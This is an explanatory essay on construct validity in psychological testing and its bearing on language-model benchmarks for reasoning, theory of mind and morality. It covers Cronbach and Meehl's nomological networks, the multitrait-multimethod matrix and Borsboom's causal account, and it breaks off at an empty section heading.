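# Construct validity for abstract constructs: reasoning, theory of mind and morality

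## What a test of an unobservable attribute has to show

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the attribute that its makers say it measures. The term comes from psychology, where researchers cannot observe attributes such as intelligence or anxiety directly. They infer the attribute from people's answers to a test, so they need to show that the test measures that attribute and not a different one. The American psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote the classic account of the idea in 1955. Computer scientists have since adopted it because they now test language models (AI systems that produce text) for reasoning, morality and theory of mind, the capacity to work out what others believe, want or intend.

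### Constructs, items and scores

A school spelling test, for example, is meant to measure how well a pupil spells. The teacher cannot observe that ability directly, only the words the pupil writes, so spelling ability is a construct, which Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, define as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Each word on the teacher's list is a test item. A marking rule turns each answer into a number, and the score is the sum or average of those numbers. The test has high reliability if a pupil gets about the same score next week, or from a second marker.

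Reliability alone does not make a test valid. If a teacher consistently takes off marks for untidy handwriting, the scores will be repeatable but will partly measure handwriting. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the evaluation of language models, points out that a test can yield the same score every time and still miss much of the construct.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to evaluate language models. The teacher's spelling test becomes a benchmark when a language model takes it instead of a pupil. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, gives the example of an item where the model must supply the next number in the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. The answer 21 counts as an error of 0, any other answer as an error of 1, and the average error over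 all items is the score. Psychological tests have nearly the same parts, but psychologists have thought for much longer about what a score means.

### Criteria and universes of content

For spelling, the older methods of validation work well. One of them needs a criterion, an independent measure of what the tester cares about. The tester collects test scores and criterion measures for the same people and computes the correlation, which measures how closely the two sets of scores rise and fall together. When the criterion measure comes later, the study concerns predictive validity. For example, an employer who doesn't care whether applicants can manipulate wooden blocks may still use a block test if its scores predict good work. When the test and criterion measure come at about the same time, the study concerns concurrent validity, as when a school wants to replace dictation with a multiple-choice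 spelling test and checks that the two agree.

Content validity does not require a criterion. The tester defines a universe of items, meaning everything that could properly appear on the test, and samples from it systematically. For a spelling test, the words in a dictionary could serve as that universe.

Dictation can serve as the criterion for spelling only because everyone already agrees that spelling means writing words down correctly. Anyone who doubted this would want a second criterion to check dictation against, and then a third to check the second. Cronbach and Meehl saw construct validation as the only way out of this regress and called for it wherever "no criterion or universe of content is accepted as entirely adequate".

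Reasoning, theory of mind and morality all meet that description. Psychologists test reasoning with number sequences, syllogisms and analogies, but people also say a lawyer reasons well when she finds a way through a complicated case, and nobody has a complete list of reasoning tasks to sample from. Outcomes such as exam results or success at work also depend on memory, knowledge and effort. People use theory of mind in conversation, in games, when they lie and when they are tactful, and there is no separate record of what one person has understood about another's mind. Specialists disagree about which kind of validation suits tests of theory of mind. *Points of contention in measure evaluation*, a reply in one such dispute, attributes it to one side reasoning from construct validity and the other, implicitly, from content validity.

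To test morality, a tester might use the verdicts of a panel of judges as the criterion. That works only if the judges' own moral judgement is good, which would also have to be tested. Cronbach and Meehl described a similar case, in which a psychologist wants to know whether a certain score on a drawing test indicates "compulsive rigidity" and uses a psychiatrist's ratings as the criterion. The psychiatrist explains that one patient seemed easy-going but leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter, which tipped the rating towards "rigid". The drawing test may be as good or as poor a sample of rigidity as straightening the blotter, so it is arbitrary to call one the test and the other the criterion.

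A test can still be validated without a sound criterion. People first judged temperature by touch. The height of a mercury column roughly matched what they felt, different observers got similar readings, and samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. Kinetic theory eventually explained why heat makes mercury expand, and by then the thermometer was much more trustworthy than touch, the original criterion. Cronbach and Meehl thought that intelligence tests had developed in the same way. Alfred Binet's scale was accepted because its scores tended to agree with teachers' judgements, but by the 1950s a psychologist who saw a child with an IQ of 135 and complaints from three teachers would look for what had distorted the teachers' view.

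### Faults and evidence

Construct underrepresentation means that a test leaves out important parts of the construct, as a spelling test does if it contains only words like "lamp" and "tent" and none like "yacht". *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from AI. Some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bars calculators. The setters chose numbers that are easy to handle by hand, so a high score is poor evidence that a model can do arithmetic with large numbers.

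A test can also measure something besides the construct. The resulting differences in scores are called construct-irrelevant variance. A pupil with poor hearing loses marks in dictation for words he could have spelled. A language model may find the right answer to a reasoning problem and still fail the item because it did not follow a strict output format. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues examined require such a format. Irrelevant factors can also raise scores. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) borrows the term "construct-irrelevant easiness" for this and applies it to candidates who simply copy the AI's answer on tests that permit AI use. A language model gains in a similar way from contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in its training data.

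Testers look for these faults by examining how a test's scores relate to other scores. Convergent evidence consists of correlations with measures of the same or related constructs. For example, pupils with higher marks on a spelling test should make fewer spelling mistakes in their essays. Discriminant evidence consists of weak correlations with measures of unrelated constructs. If the spelling marks correlate as strongly with hearing test results as with spelling accuracy in the essays, the test has a fault that convergent evidence alone would not have revealed.

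Process evidence concerns how test takers arrive at their answers. Two pupils might both score twenty out of twenty on a spelling test, one because they know how English spelling works and the other because they memorised the list. A teacher can tell them apart only by looking at their working or testing them on a new list. Bean and colleagues note that for many attributes that benchmarks target, how a model reaches an answer matters as much as whether the answer is right.

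### The committee on test standards

The term "construct validity" came from a committee of the American Psychological Association (APA). By the late 1940s American schools, hospitals, prisons and firms were using psychological tests on a large scale, and many of the people who gave them had little training. While the APA was drafting its first code of ethics, the drafters ran into technical questions about tests that they could not settle, so in 1950 it set up a separate committee on test standards, chaired by Cronbach. Meehl and a colleague, R. C. Challman, first formulated the idea while considering how the committee's proposals would apply to projective techniques, in which a person interprets ambiguous material such as ink blots. These techniques are meant to measure hidden dispositions for which clinicians can hardly find any criterion. The committee's *Technical Recommendations* of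 1954 listed construct validity beside predictive, concurrent and content validity. Cronbach and Meehl elaborated the idea themselves in their 1955 article, and warned that the committee would probably not have agreed on all of it.

*Much Ado about Test Standards in Postwar US Psychology* (Kindel, 2022) describes a dispute over an early draft of the committee's report, which used several existing tests as bad examples. One was the Study of Values, a questionnaire that Gordon Allport, a former president of the APA, had published with Philip Vernon in 1931. It scored people on six values, including the "theoretical", the love of reason and truth. In the draft, the committee objected that Allport and Vernon had described this value at length without offering evidence that high scorers pursued truth. The committee also objected that people whose theoretical bent ran towards history or law had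 no way to show it in their answers, a flaw later called construct underrepresentation. It further objected that someone who merely enjoyed the mechanical side of research could score as high as someone who enjoyed building theories, a flaw later called construct-irrelevant variance.

Allport came across a draft of the report by chance in the autumn of 1951 and wrote Cronbach a sharp letter. He argued both that his questionnaire, the Study of Values, was not meant to predict people's occupations and that it did predict them, which left the actual criticism unanswered. His broader objection, that rigid standards might silence researchers with unconventional ideas about personality, was stronger. Later drafts did not mention the Study of Values, and the published report left psychologists free to decide how to validate their tests. DeWitt Sell, a psychologist in Ohio's prison service with less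 standing than Allport, had less success. He protested against the report's criticism of his test after publication, and Cronbach conceded only a minor error.

According to *History of the Standards*, the 1954 document was the first of six sets of American test standards, the most recent from 2014. The division of validity into content, criterion and construct validity did not last as long. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick called it "fragmented and incomplete" and treated all validity as construct validity.

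### Benchmarks for language models

Freiesleben warns that calling a benchmark a test of reasoning or morality can mislead. When people hear that someone reasons well, they expect that person to do well on many other tasks and to have related abilities, and they carry these expectations over to language models. Epoch AI, a research group, gave six recent models tasks from its staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch sets for employees, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark results. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, offer some reasons why benchmark results and performance on real work can differ. Benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to the benchmark, as schools teach to an exam. These are again the faults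 of underrepresentation and irrelevant easiness, respectively.

Bean and colleagues systematically reviewed how much validation benchmark makers do. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. A language model, GPT-4o mini, screened these down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers then picked out the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. One reviewer per article answered a codebook of questions about the attribute, the task, the scoring and the article's claims. Pairs of reviewers coded 46 of the articles independently, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This agreement is only moderate, so the review's percentages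 are better read as estimates than as exact counts.

Reasoning was the most common target, at 18.5% of the benchmarks. Of the articles, 78.2% defined what they meant to measure, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested. Convenience sampling, which means using whatever data is readily available, supplied all the items in 12.3% of the benchmarks and some of the items in another 27.0%. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, so readers of most articles could not tell a real difference between two models from noise.

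Just over half of the articles (53.4%) gave some evidence that their benchmark was valid, and even an argument that the design better captured what users want counted as evidence. About a third (35.2%) compared results with those on similar benchmarks, the usual source of convergent evidence. The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, where practice may be better or worse.

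Bean and colleagues find that GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school maths word problems, is generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths. However, models do markedly worse on new questions of the same kind, which suggests contamination. Bean and colleagues also question using the score as a measure of logical reasoning. GSM8K's own creators attribute its difficulty partly to reading comprehension.

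A survey of articles can show only what authors wrote down, and a benchmark might be sound even if nobody has published the evidence. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, labelled and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure, and compared the resulting model rankings. Rankings from capability benchmarks with different labels, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed as closely as rankings from those with the same label. Among the safety benchmarks, rankings often agreed only weakly even within a label. Ranking models by their accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, gave results closer to the rankings from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks. Developers often report this accuracy score as their only measure of bias when they release a model.

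These correlations can be explained in more than one way. As Desai and colleagues note, two reasoning benchmarks may disagree because one of them is bad, or because their makers mean different and equally legitimate things by reasoning. When reasoning and knowledge benchmarks agree, they may be failing to separate two abilities, or the abilities may really go together in language models. More scores of the same kind will not show which explanation is right without a prior view of what reasoning is and what a valid test of it would look like.

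Three accounts of construct validity differ over what a construct is, what validity is a property of, and what evidence is needed. For Cronbach and Meehl, a construct gets its meaning from its relations to other constructs and to observations. Denny Borsboom, a Dutch psychologist, requires it to be a real attribute of the test taker. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, both specialists in educational testing, say less about the construct itself and more about the conclusions people draw from scores. They treat validity as a property of the interpretation and use of the scores, while Borsboom treats it as a property of the test. Cronbach and Meehl write of defending a proposed interpretation of a test. As evidence, they ask for the pattern of correlations that the theory of the construct predicts. Borsboom asks for proof that differences in the attribute cause differences in the scores. Messick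 and Kane ask for support for every step from the score to the conclusion or decision based on it.

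## A construct defined by its relations to other things

Cronbach and Meehl built their account on a theory of how scientific terms get their meaning. Logical empiricists such as Carl Hempel held that nobody can define a word like "electron" by pointing at an observation. The word gets its meaning from the laws physicists state about electrons, and only some of these laws involve anything an instrument can register. Hempel pictured a theory as a net, with theoretical terms as the knots and laws as the threads. Cronbach and Meehl, whose account Freiesleben places in this tradition, call such a system of laws a nomological network. On their view, the only scientific way to say what anxiety is would be to state the laws about it.

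### Laws and principles

A network can contain three kinds of law. The first links two observable quantities. For example, students whose palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam also tend to sweat at the threat of failing mathematics. The second links a construct, such as proneness to anxiety, to something observable, such as sweating palms. The third links two constructs, such as proneness to anxiety and low self-esteem. Even a modest statistical tendency counts as a law here.

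Cronbach and Meehl state six principles:

1. To make clear what something is, scientifically, means to set out the laws in which it occurs.
2. The laws may be of any of the three kinds, and they may be statistical or strict.
3. A construct is admissible only if it belongs to a network in which at least some laws involve observable quantities. Many steps of reasoning may lie between the construct and those observations.
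4. Researchers learn more about a construct by adding laws to its network or by making the existing ones more definite. New constructs have few connections. In 1955 the electron had more accepted properties than the neutrino.
5. A new construct or law earns its place if it leads to further laws that observation confirms, or if fewer laws are then enough to predict the same observations. When observations do not fit, scientists have some freedom to choose which part of the network to change.
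6. Two very different procedures measure the same thing if the network ties both to the same construct. Physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and the temperature of the gas in a room, although they measure the two in entirely different ways.

These principles explain how a test can become more trustworthy than the criterion first used to validate it, as the thermometer did. Cronbach and Meehl call this the "bootstraps" effect. Thermometer readings agreed roughly with touch, but they also turned out to be related to other quantities by laws, such as a nearly linear relation with the pressure of a gas. On a winter morning a metal railing feels colder than a wooden door, but a thermometer gives the same reading for both. Trusting touch would mean giving up a whole set of well-confirmed laws, while trusting the thermometer only requires explaining why the metal feels colder, which is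 that it draws heat from the hand faster than wood does. A psychological test can become more trustworthy than its criterion in the same way, but only if its scores are also lawfully related to other things. If all we know about a test is that it agrees with teachers' ratings, we have no grounds for preferring the test when the two conflict.

The account also requires the people who use a construct to accept largely the same network. Suppose one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean open assault on others, while another also counts repressed hostility. Evidence that persuades the second that a test measures aggressiveness may persuade the first that it does not. Cronbach and Meehl therefore ask test makers to state their theory clearly enough for others to accept or reject it. A user who rejects the theory has to validate the test again.

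Defining a construct by its relations to other things is a lot to ask of psychologists. *Theory Construction Methodology* describes psychology as a discipline in which theories usually come from individuals or small groups and few people build on them together. It quotes the psychologist Walter Mischel, who compared theories to toothbrushes because "no self-respecting person wants to use anyone else's".

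### Is it anxiety?

Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an invented test, X, whose scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed a psychology exam. Until someone says what X measures, the correlation needs no interpretation beyond how well X predicts sweating. Once someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, other explanations become possible. For example, X could measure academic ambition, and ambitious students could sweat at bad marks. The table lists each result in the example with a rival explanation it counts against.

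| Result | Rival reading |
|---|---|
| X correlates .50 with palm sweating at news of failure in psychology | X has nothing to do with reactions to threat |
| Sweating over psychology correlates .60 with sweating over mathematics | The sweating reflects feelings about psychology alone |
| X correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness | X reflects only a bodily reaction that has no bearing on everyday behaviour |
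| X correlates .55 with the loss of intellectual efficiency under painful electric shocks | X measures worry about exams |
| X correlates .68 with the Taylor Anxiety Scale | X measures something unrelated to what psychologists already call anxiety |
| Average X scores fall in this order: patients with anxiety states, patients with reactive depression, normal people, psychopathic personalities | X measures mental disturbance in general |
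| X has negligible correlations with social class, vocational aim and values | X measures academic ambition |

Cronbach and Meehl name only academic ambition as a rival reading. The other readings come from asking what else could have produced each result. If X measured mental disturbance in general, for instance, psychopathic patients should score above normal people, but they score below them. The case against ambition depends on a small theory that ambitious students differ from others in class background, career plans or values. Without that assumption, the negligible correlations would not rule out ambition.

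The theory also determines which results support a test's validity. A test of attitudes to the church should separate churchgoers from other people, but if it separated them perfectly, it would probably be measuring attendance. Children's scores on an intelligence item should rise with age, yet Cronbach and Meehl would distrust an item that correlated .95 with age among primary school pupils. Coaching that raises pupils' scores on a test of intellectual ability counts against the test only if their schoolwork does not also improve. Even close agreement among a test's own items can count against it, unless the theory predicts that agreement.

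### Limits on the construct's share

Cronbach and Meehl asked researchers to estimate a test's degree of validity, not just conclude that it "is valid". They expressed this degree as the share of the variance in scores (how much scores differ from person to person) that the construct accounts for. Researchers can rarely calculate this share exactly, but they can use correlations to set limits on it.

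Their example is a supposed test of creativity, where creativity is defined as independent of knowledge. The test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common, here 0.40² = 0.16. At least 16% of the test's reliable variance (the part that is not random error) therefore has nothing to do with creativity, and at most 84% can reflect it. The test also correlates .60 with performance on laboratory puzzles that call for some creativity. Since 0.60² = 0.36, the lower limit on the share that reflects creativity is 36%.

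The upper limit depends on the assumption that creativity plays no part in the arithmetic scores, and the lower limit on the assumption that creativity is the only thing the test and the puzzles share. If the second assumption holds, the correlation of .60 is the product of the test's and the puzzles' correlations with creativity. If the puzzles were a perfect measure, the test's correlation with creativity would be .60 and the share exactly 36%. If the puzzles correlated only .80 with creativity, the test would have to correlate .75 with it, and the share would be 56%.

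Suppose that persistence, which is independent of creativity, also helps people on both the test and the puzzles. The test might correlate .50 with creativity and .50 with persistence, and the puzzles .60 with each. The test and the puzzles would still correlate .60, because (.50 × .60) + (.50 × .60) = .60, but creativity would account for only 25% of the variance in the test. Cronbach and Meehl call the lower limit tentative for this reason. Both limits also depend on the assumption that the relations between the variables are linear.

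### Separating the trait from the method

Two tests often share a format, which has nothing to do with either construct. If X in the anxiety example is a questionnaire like the Taylor scale, part of their correlation of .68 may come from the way people fill in questionnaires. To detect this, Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods each and putting all the correlations in one table. In one of their examples, people answered verbal and pictorial questions that tested their knowledge of mechanical and electrical facts. The figures in brackets are reliabilities.

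| | Mechanical, verbal | Electrical, verbal | Mechanical, pictorial | Electrical, pictorial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical, verbal | (.89) | | | |
| Electrical, verbal | .63 | (.71) | | |
| Mechanical, pictorial | .61 | .45 | (.82) | |
| Electrical, pictorial | .49 | .51 | .64 | (.67) |

Campbell and Fiske set four conditions. First, measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate substantially, and here they do, at .61 for mechanical knowledge and .51 for electrical knowledge. Second, these correlations should exceed those between tests that share neither trait nor method, which are .49 and .45. They do, though only just for electrical knowledge. Third, they should exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method, but they are lower, since those correlations are .63 and .64. A person's score on the verbal test of mechanical knowledge predicts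 their score on the verbal test of electrical knowledge slightly better than it predicts their score on the pictorial test of mechanical knowledge. Fourth, the traits should show the same pattern of correlations with each other whatever the method, which can be checked only with at least three traits.

The psychologist Philip Vernon estimated that a general factor accounted for 61% of the systematic variance in these scores, the verbal or pictorial format for a little over 21%, and mechanical or electrical content for a little over 11%. Campbell and Fiske add that nobody can tell what the general factor is. It might be workshop experience, which is part of what the tests are meant to measure, or skill at multiple-choice questions, which all four tests used.

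The matrix can also provide evidence against a construct. In 1936 Robert L. Thorndike analysed a test of social intelligence whose parts covered memory for names and faces, sense of humour and the recognition of mental states. Campbell and Fiske rearrange six of his variables as a matrix. The three social subtests correlate .30, .23 and .31 with each other, an average of .28. Their correlations with subtests of general mental alertness in a different format average .33. On average, then, a social subtest predicted scores on the other social subtests slightly less well than it predicted scores on the mental alertness subtests. The data gave no reason to treat social intelligence as a separate ability, at least as this test measured it.

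Campbell and Fiske found few such matrices in the literature, and in most of those, method accounted for more variance than trait. Their procedure requires less theory than the nomological account does. A researcher only has to claim that a trait shows up under more than one method and differs from certain other traits. They thought this had to come first, because a shared method could otherwise produce the correlations that the theory predicts. A matrix also gives evidence of differences only between the traits it includes. Social poise, for example, may be easy to distinguish from an interest in art but hard to distinguish from leadership.

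The full design is laborious because researchers must measure every trait by every method. Trochim, in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, gives this as one reason they have rarely used it. Another is that many wanted a single coefficient, but interpreting the matrix requires judgement.

### Stating how valid a test is

In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack (2021) complains that few researchers quantify validity, as Cronbach and Meehl recommended. Most articles only say that a measure has shown construct validity, as if validity were all or nothing, and some cite the measure's reliability as evidence. Limited evidence from multimethod studies suggests that about 30 to 50% of the variance in rating scales is valid. *Why Conventional Practices in Construct Validation Provide Limited Evidence of Construct Validity* criticizes some common checks because they are unlikely to fail.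 For example, two similar questionnaires will probably correlate positively whatever they measure.

Schimmack proposes writing the network as a structural equation model, a set of equations that relate latent variables (unobserved variables that account for correlations among observed scores) to each other and to the scores. This requires at least three methods of measuring a trait. With only two, a correlation of .40 between self-ratings and friends' ratings could arise because both correlate .63 with the trait, or because one correlates .80 and the other .50. A third method leaves only one solution, provided that the methods share nothing but the trait. The valid share of the variance in method 1 is then r₁₂ × r₁₃ / r₂₃, where r₁₂ is the correlation between methods 1 and 2, and so on.

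Schimmack reproduces correlations from research on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in which mothers, fathers and teachers rated how well children listen. Mothers' ratings correlate .558 with fathers' and .450 with teachers', and fathers' correlate .436 with teachers'. The formula gives a valid share of 58% for mothers, 54% for fathers and 35% for teachers. But parents see the child in the same home and talk to each other, so they may share errors unrelated to listening. Such errors would make the parents' figures too high and the teachers' too low.

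The bigger difficulty is identifying which construct the valid variance reflects. Until that is settled, a precise percentage is of little use. The same adults also rated how organised the children were, and in a structural equation model the latent variables for listening and being organised correlated .99. Mothers, fathers and teachers agreed with one another, but their ratings did not distinguish listening from being organised.

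Kane thinks the programme is too demanding, because most areas of research lack the theory it requires. Schimmack grants that this may be true of educational testing, but he denies that it is true of research whose purpose is to test psychological theories. He points out that researchers in industrial psychology have produced estimates with only rudimentary causal theories. Cronbach and Meehl offer some support to both sides. They wanted the degree of validity stated as definitely as possible, but they also wrote that a single coefficient cannot usually express it.

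### When a prediction fails

A psychologist who predicts that high scorers on test X will sweat under threat makes at least three assumptions: that X measures proneness to anxiety, that anxious people sweat when threatened, and that the experiment threatened them. If the high scorers do not sweat, any of these may be false. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued that scientists never test a hypothesis on its own. Cronbach and Meehl give the same three explanations for a failed prediction: the test does not measure the construct, the network is wrong, or the experiment was poor. Campbell and Fiske add that there may be no single trait to measure, and that each method may instead bring out a different habit.

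The problem is less severe where either the test or the theory has independent support. A new failure counts mainly against the test if many different predictions have already confirmed the theory, and against the theory if the test has the longer record. Cronbach and Meehl thought that most cases in the psychology of their day lay somewhere between. They imagine a study of paranoid patients' responses to ink blots. The orthodox theory of paranoia predicted that these responses would contain more signs of homosexuality than usual, but the study finds no more. The result casts doubt on the link between the sign and the theory, but doesn't show which of the two to revise.

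They advise test users to put the burden of proof on the test and stop relying on it until someone has reconciled it with the theory. They allow test developers to blame the theory privately, but the developers must then revise it and collect new data. For language models, Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, since benchmark makers have only begun to adopt rigorous validation.

The Duhem-Quine problem gives the developer of a weakly supported test much room to save it, though physicists face the same problem, so it is not specific to the nomological account. Cronbach and Meehl tried to limit this room by insisting that a single sound negative finding can overturn a whole theoretical structure, and they rejected the overall system of interpretation for the Rorschach ink-blot test for this reason. Their position is hard to reconcile with their principle that scientists may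 choose which part of the network to alter, because a defender of the Rorschach could always alter another part.

### Constructs that change with their networks

If a construct gets its meaning from its network, anyone who changes the network also changes the construct. Cronbach and Meehl accept this and illustrate it with a researcher who builds an intelligence test from seven subtests. Scores on vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and finding similarities correlate, while scores on reaction time, touch sensitivity and bisecting lines do not, so the researcher concludes that intelligence is skill with words. Low scorers also misread complex directions and fall for bad arguments, which fits this definition. But then a test with wooden blocks, explained in mime, is found to measure the same common factor, and the researcher has to redefine intelligence again.

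It is unclear whether these are three theories of one construct or theories of three different constructs. If the constructs differ, the later findings do not correct the earlier ones, and a test developer can rescue any test by redefining what it measures. Cronbach and Meehl require a new body of data before anyone publishes a revised interpretation. This requirement stops people from fitting the definition to results they already have, but it does not show whether the construct is still the same.

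Stone (2021), in *Psychological Construct Validity*, asks instead when a revision counts as progress. She argues that it must cohere with the epistemic goals of the research field, and that those goals must themselves pass a test of explanatory coherence. The history of temperature suggests that it also matters how many of a construct's known relations survive the revision. Kinetic theory changed what physicists meant by "temperature", but most of the old laws about melting points and gas pressure survived, so there was good reason to say that they were still talking about the same thing. When a psychological construct has only four or five known relations and loses one, there is much less reason to say so.

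### Networks too thin to single out a construct

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, object that networks give hardly any psychological term an unambiguous meaning. In the anxiety example, a general proneness to distress, including sadness and irritability as well as anxiety, would also predict all the positive correlations. The only result that gives much reason to prefer the narrower construct is that patients with anxiety states score higher than patients with depression, and that is one comparison between two groups. If several attributes fit a network equally well, the network does not determine which of them the test measures.

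Cronbach and Meehl describe a richer case, the Pd ("psychopathic deviate") scale of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Its makers developed the scale on hospital patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Later studies found high scores among hunters who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors, and school pupils whose classmates thought them irresponsible. High scores also predicted dropping out of high school, and supervisors tended to describe high-scoring nurses as not shy and unafraid of mental patients. No simple description of behaviour covers both the hunters and the actors. Yet clinicians who knew the scale could readily guess such results, so they must have had some theory of what it measures. Cronbach and Meehl call this network sketchy but "far from vacuous". However, they do not write out its laws, so the theory remains mainly in the minds of experienced clinicians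 and is hard for others to test.

Cronbach and Meehl acknowledged this weakness. They wrote that psychology works with "crude, half-explicit formulations" and that a very incomplete network leaves the meaning of its constructs "disturbingly loose". Psychologists will be able to say precisely what anxiety is only when they know all the laws about it. They saw this as normal for a young science, since even physics only approximates the ideal of a complete network. That is a fair reply to anyone who demands perfect definitions, but it is less help to someone who has to decide now whether a particular test measures anxiety or general distress.

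Freiesleben replies to Borsboom that thin networks are a fault of psychological practice, not of the nomological account. Psychologists can rarely give the same people tests of dozens of constructs, while researchers can easily run a language model on one more benchmark. More tests would add more correlations, but these would single out a construct only if rival constructs implied different correlations, and someone would first have to work out what those differences are.

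The psychologist Brian Haig objects to the idea of a network of laws itself. In *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* he urges researchers to treat theories as sets of explanations that support one another. He also separates evaluating a theory from validating a test, and recommends abductive methods, which reason from the evidence to the theory that best explains it. For the Pd scale, a researcher might propose that high scorers feel little fear, which would make some of them careless with guns and others at ease on a stage. This hypothesis would explain several otherwise unconnected correlations, and researchers could compare it with rivals that explain fewer of them. Cronbach and Meehl already favoured constructs that reduced the number of laws needed, so Haig's proposal is partly a change of emphasis. It also requires more theory than their original account did, and most of psychology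 lacks that theory.

Borsboom and colleagues would stop looking for validity in an attribute's relations to other attributes and would study how the attribute produces the scores.

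## The view that the attribute must exist and cause the scores

In 2004, Borsboom and colleagues defined a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A mercury thermometer meets both conditions, because temperature is real and a rise in temperature makes the mercury expand. No instrument can validly measure phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, because it does not exist.

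### Fact, evidence and reference

The definition comes from a chapter of Borsboom's doctoral dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*. He expected many readers to find it almost trivial, although it contradicts most theories of validity. One reason for the conflict is that he separates validity, which is a fact about a test, from validation, which is the work of finding out whether the test is valid. An anxiety test could therefore be valid before anyone had gathered evidence for it.

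It also follows that validity does not come in degrees. A thermometer with erratic readings still measures temperature, though badly. Cronbach and Meehl asked what share of the variance in scores the construct accounts for. For Borsboom, that question is about how well a test measures, and it arises only if the test measures the right attribute.

He also separates reference from meaning. "The morning star" and "the evening star" have different meanings, since one describes a star seen at dawn and the other one seen at dusk, but both refer to Venus. A nomological network can at best give the word "intelligence" a meaning. Whether IQ tests measure intelligence depends on what the word refers to, and if it refers to nothing, they cannot measure it.

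This view helps with the nomological account's problem of whether a construct stays the same when its network changes. If "temperature" refers to a property of things, people measured the same property before and after kinetic theory, and the theory corrected their beliefs about it. It is harder to say how a word like "intelligence" comes to refer to one attribute and not to a similar one. Psychologists have to describe intelligence by what it does, because they can't point to it as astronomers can point a telescope at Venus. Such a description looks much like a small nomological network.

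### Why correlation is not measurement

In 1946 the psychologist J. P. Guilford wrote that a test is valid for anything with which it correlates. In the social sciences nearly all variables correlate at least slightly, so on this view nearly every test is valid to some degree for nearly everything. Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh likewise concluded in *Validity and Truth* that if measurement is only correlation, "everything measures everything else to a certain extent".

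Requiring a high correlation does not solve the problem. Borsboom points out that height and weight correlate about .80 in the general population, higher than any correlation in the anxiety example, yet bathroom scales do not measure height. Similarly, a device that records the loudness of thunder does not measure the intensity of lightning, even though the two probably correlate perfectly because both depend on the strength and distance of the discharge.

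Measurement can also succeed without any correlation. If a carpenter measures a hundred rods of exactly the same length, length and reading do not correlate, because neither varies, but the tape measure still works. The causal definition correctly counts it as valid, because it only requires that the readings would differ if the rods differed in length.

These examples refute any account on which one high correlation makes a test valid. They are a weaker objection to Cronbach and Meehl, who asked for a whole pattern of results. An adult who diets loses weight but not height, and a soundproof window blocks the sound of thunder but not the light from lightning, so researchers could use a network that included such facts to tell these attributes apart. But these facts describe what happens when something changes, which suggests that the most useful laws in a network are causal.

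### The latent variable model

Borsboom and colleagues replace correlation with the latent variable model, in which an unobserved attribute, written θ, lies behind the answers to all the items. The model makes two main assumptions. The first is that the expected score on each item rises with θ. The second, called local independence, is that the items are unrelated among people who have the same θ. For two items scored right or wrong, this means that

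P(both right | θ) = P(item 1 right | θ) × P(item 2 right | θ),

where the bar means "given". In the strict form of the model, nothing else affects the scores once θ is fixed, including which group the test taker belongs to (measurement invariance).

Suppose a test of verbal ability has two questions. One asks for the meaning of a word, and the other asks about a short passage. Half the pupils have high verbal ability and half have low. The table shows the proportion of each group who answer correctly.

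| | High ability | Low ability | All pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word question right | .80 | .40 | .60 |
| Passage question right | .60 | .20 | .40 |
| Both right | .48 | .08 | .28 |

Within each group the answers are independent (.80 × .60 = .48 and .40 × .20 = .08), so a teacher who knew a pupil's ability would learn nothing about the second answer from the first. Among all pupils the answers are not independent, because 28% get both right, and independence would give .60 × .40 = 24%. The two answers correlate .17, and in the model this correlation comes entirely from the mixture of abilities.

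People who design real tests usually assume that ability is continuous. In the widely used Rasch model, the chance of a right answer is e^(θ−β) / (1 + e^(θ−β)), where θ is the pupil's ability and β is the item's difficulty. A pupil whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and a pupil one unit above it has a 73% chance.

Two items can never refute such a model, because some latent variable can reproduce any positive correlation between them. More items make it testable. With four numerical test scores, for instance, a single common cause with linear effects requires that r₁₂ × r₃₄ = r₁₃ × r₂₄, where r₁₂ is the correlation between tests 1 and 2, and so on. If the correlations break this rule by more than chance allows, one attribute is not enough to explain them. Even if they satisfy it, the attribute may not be the one the test maker had in mind.

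### How the answers come about

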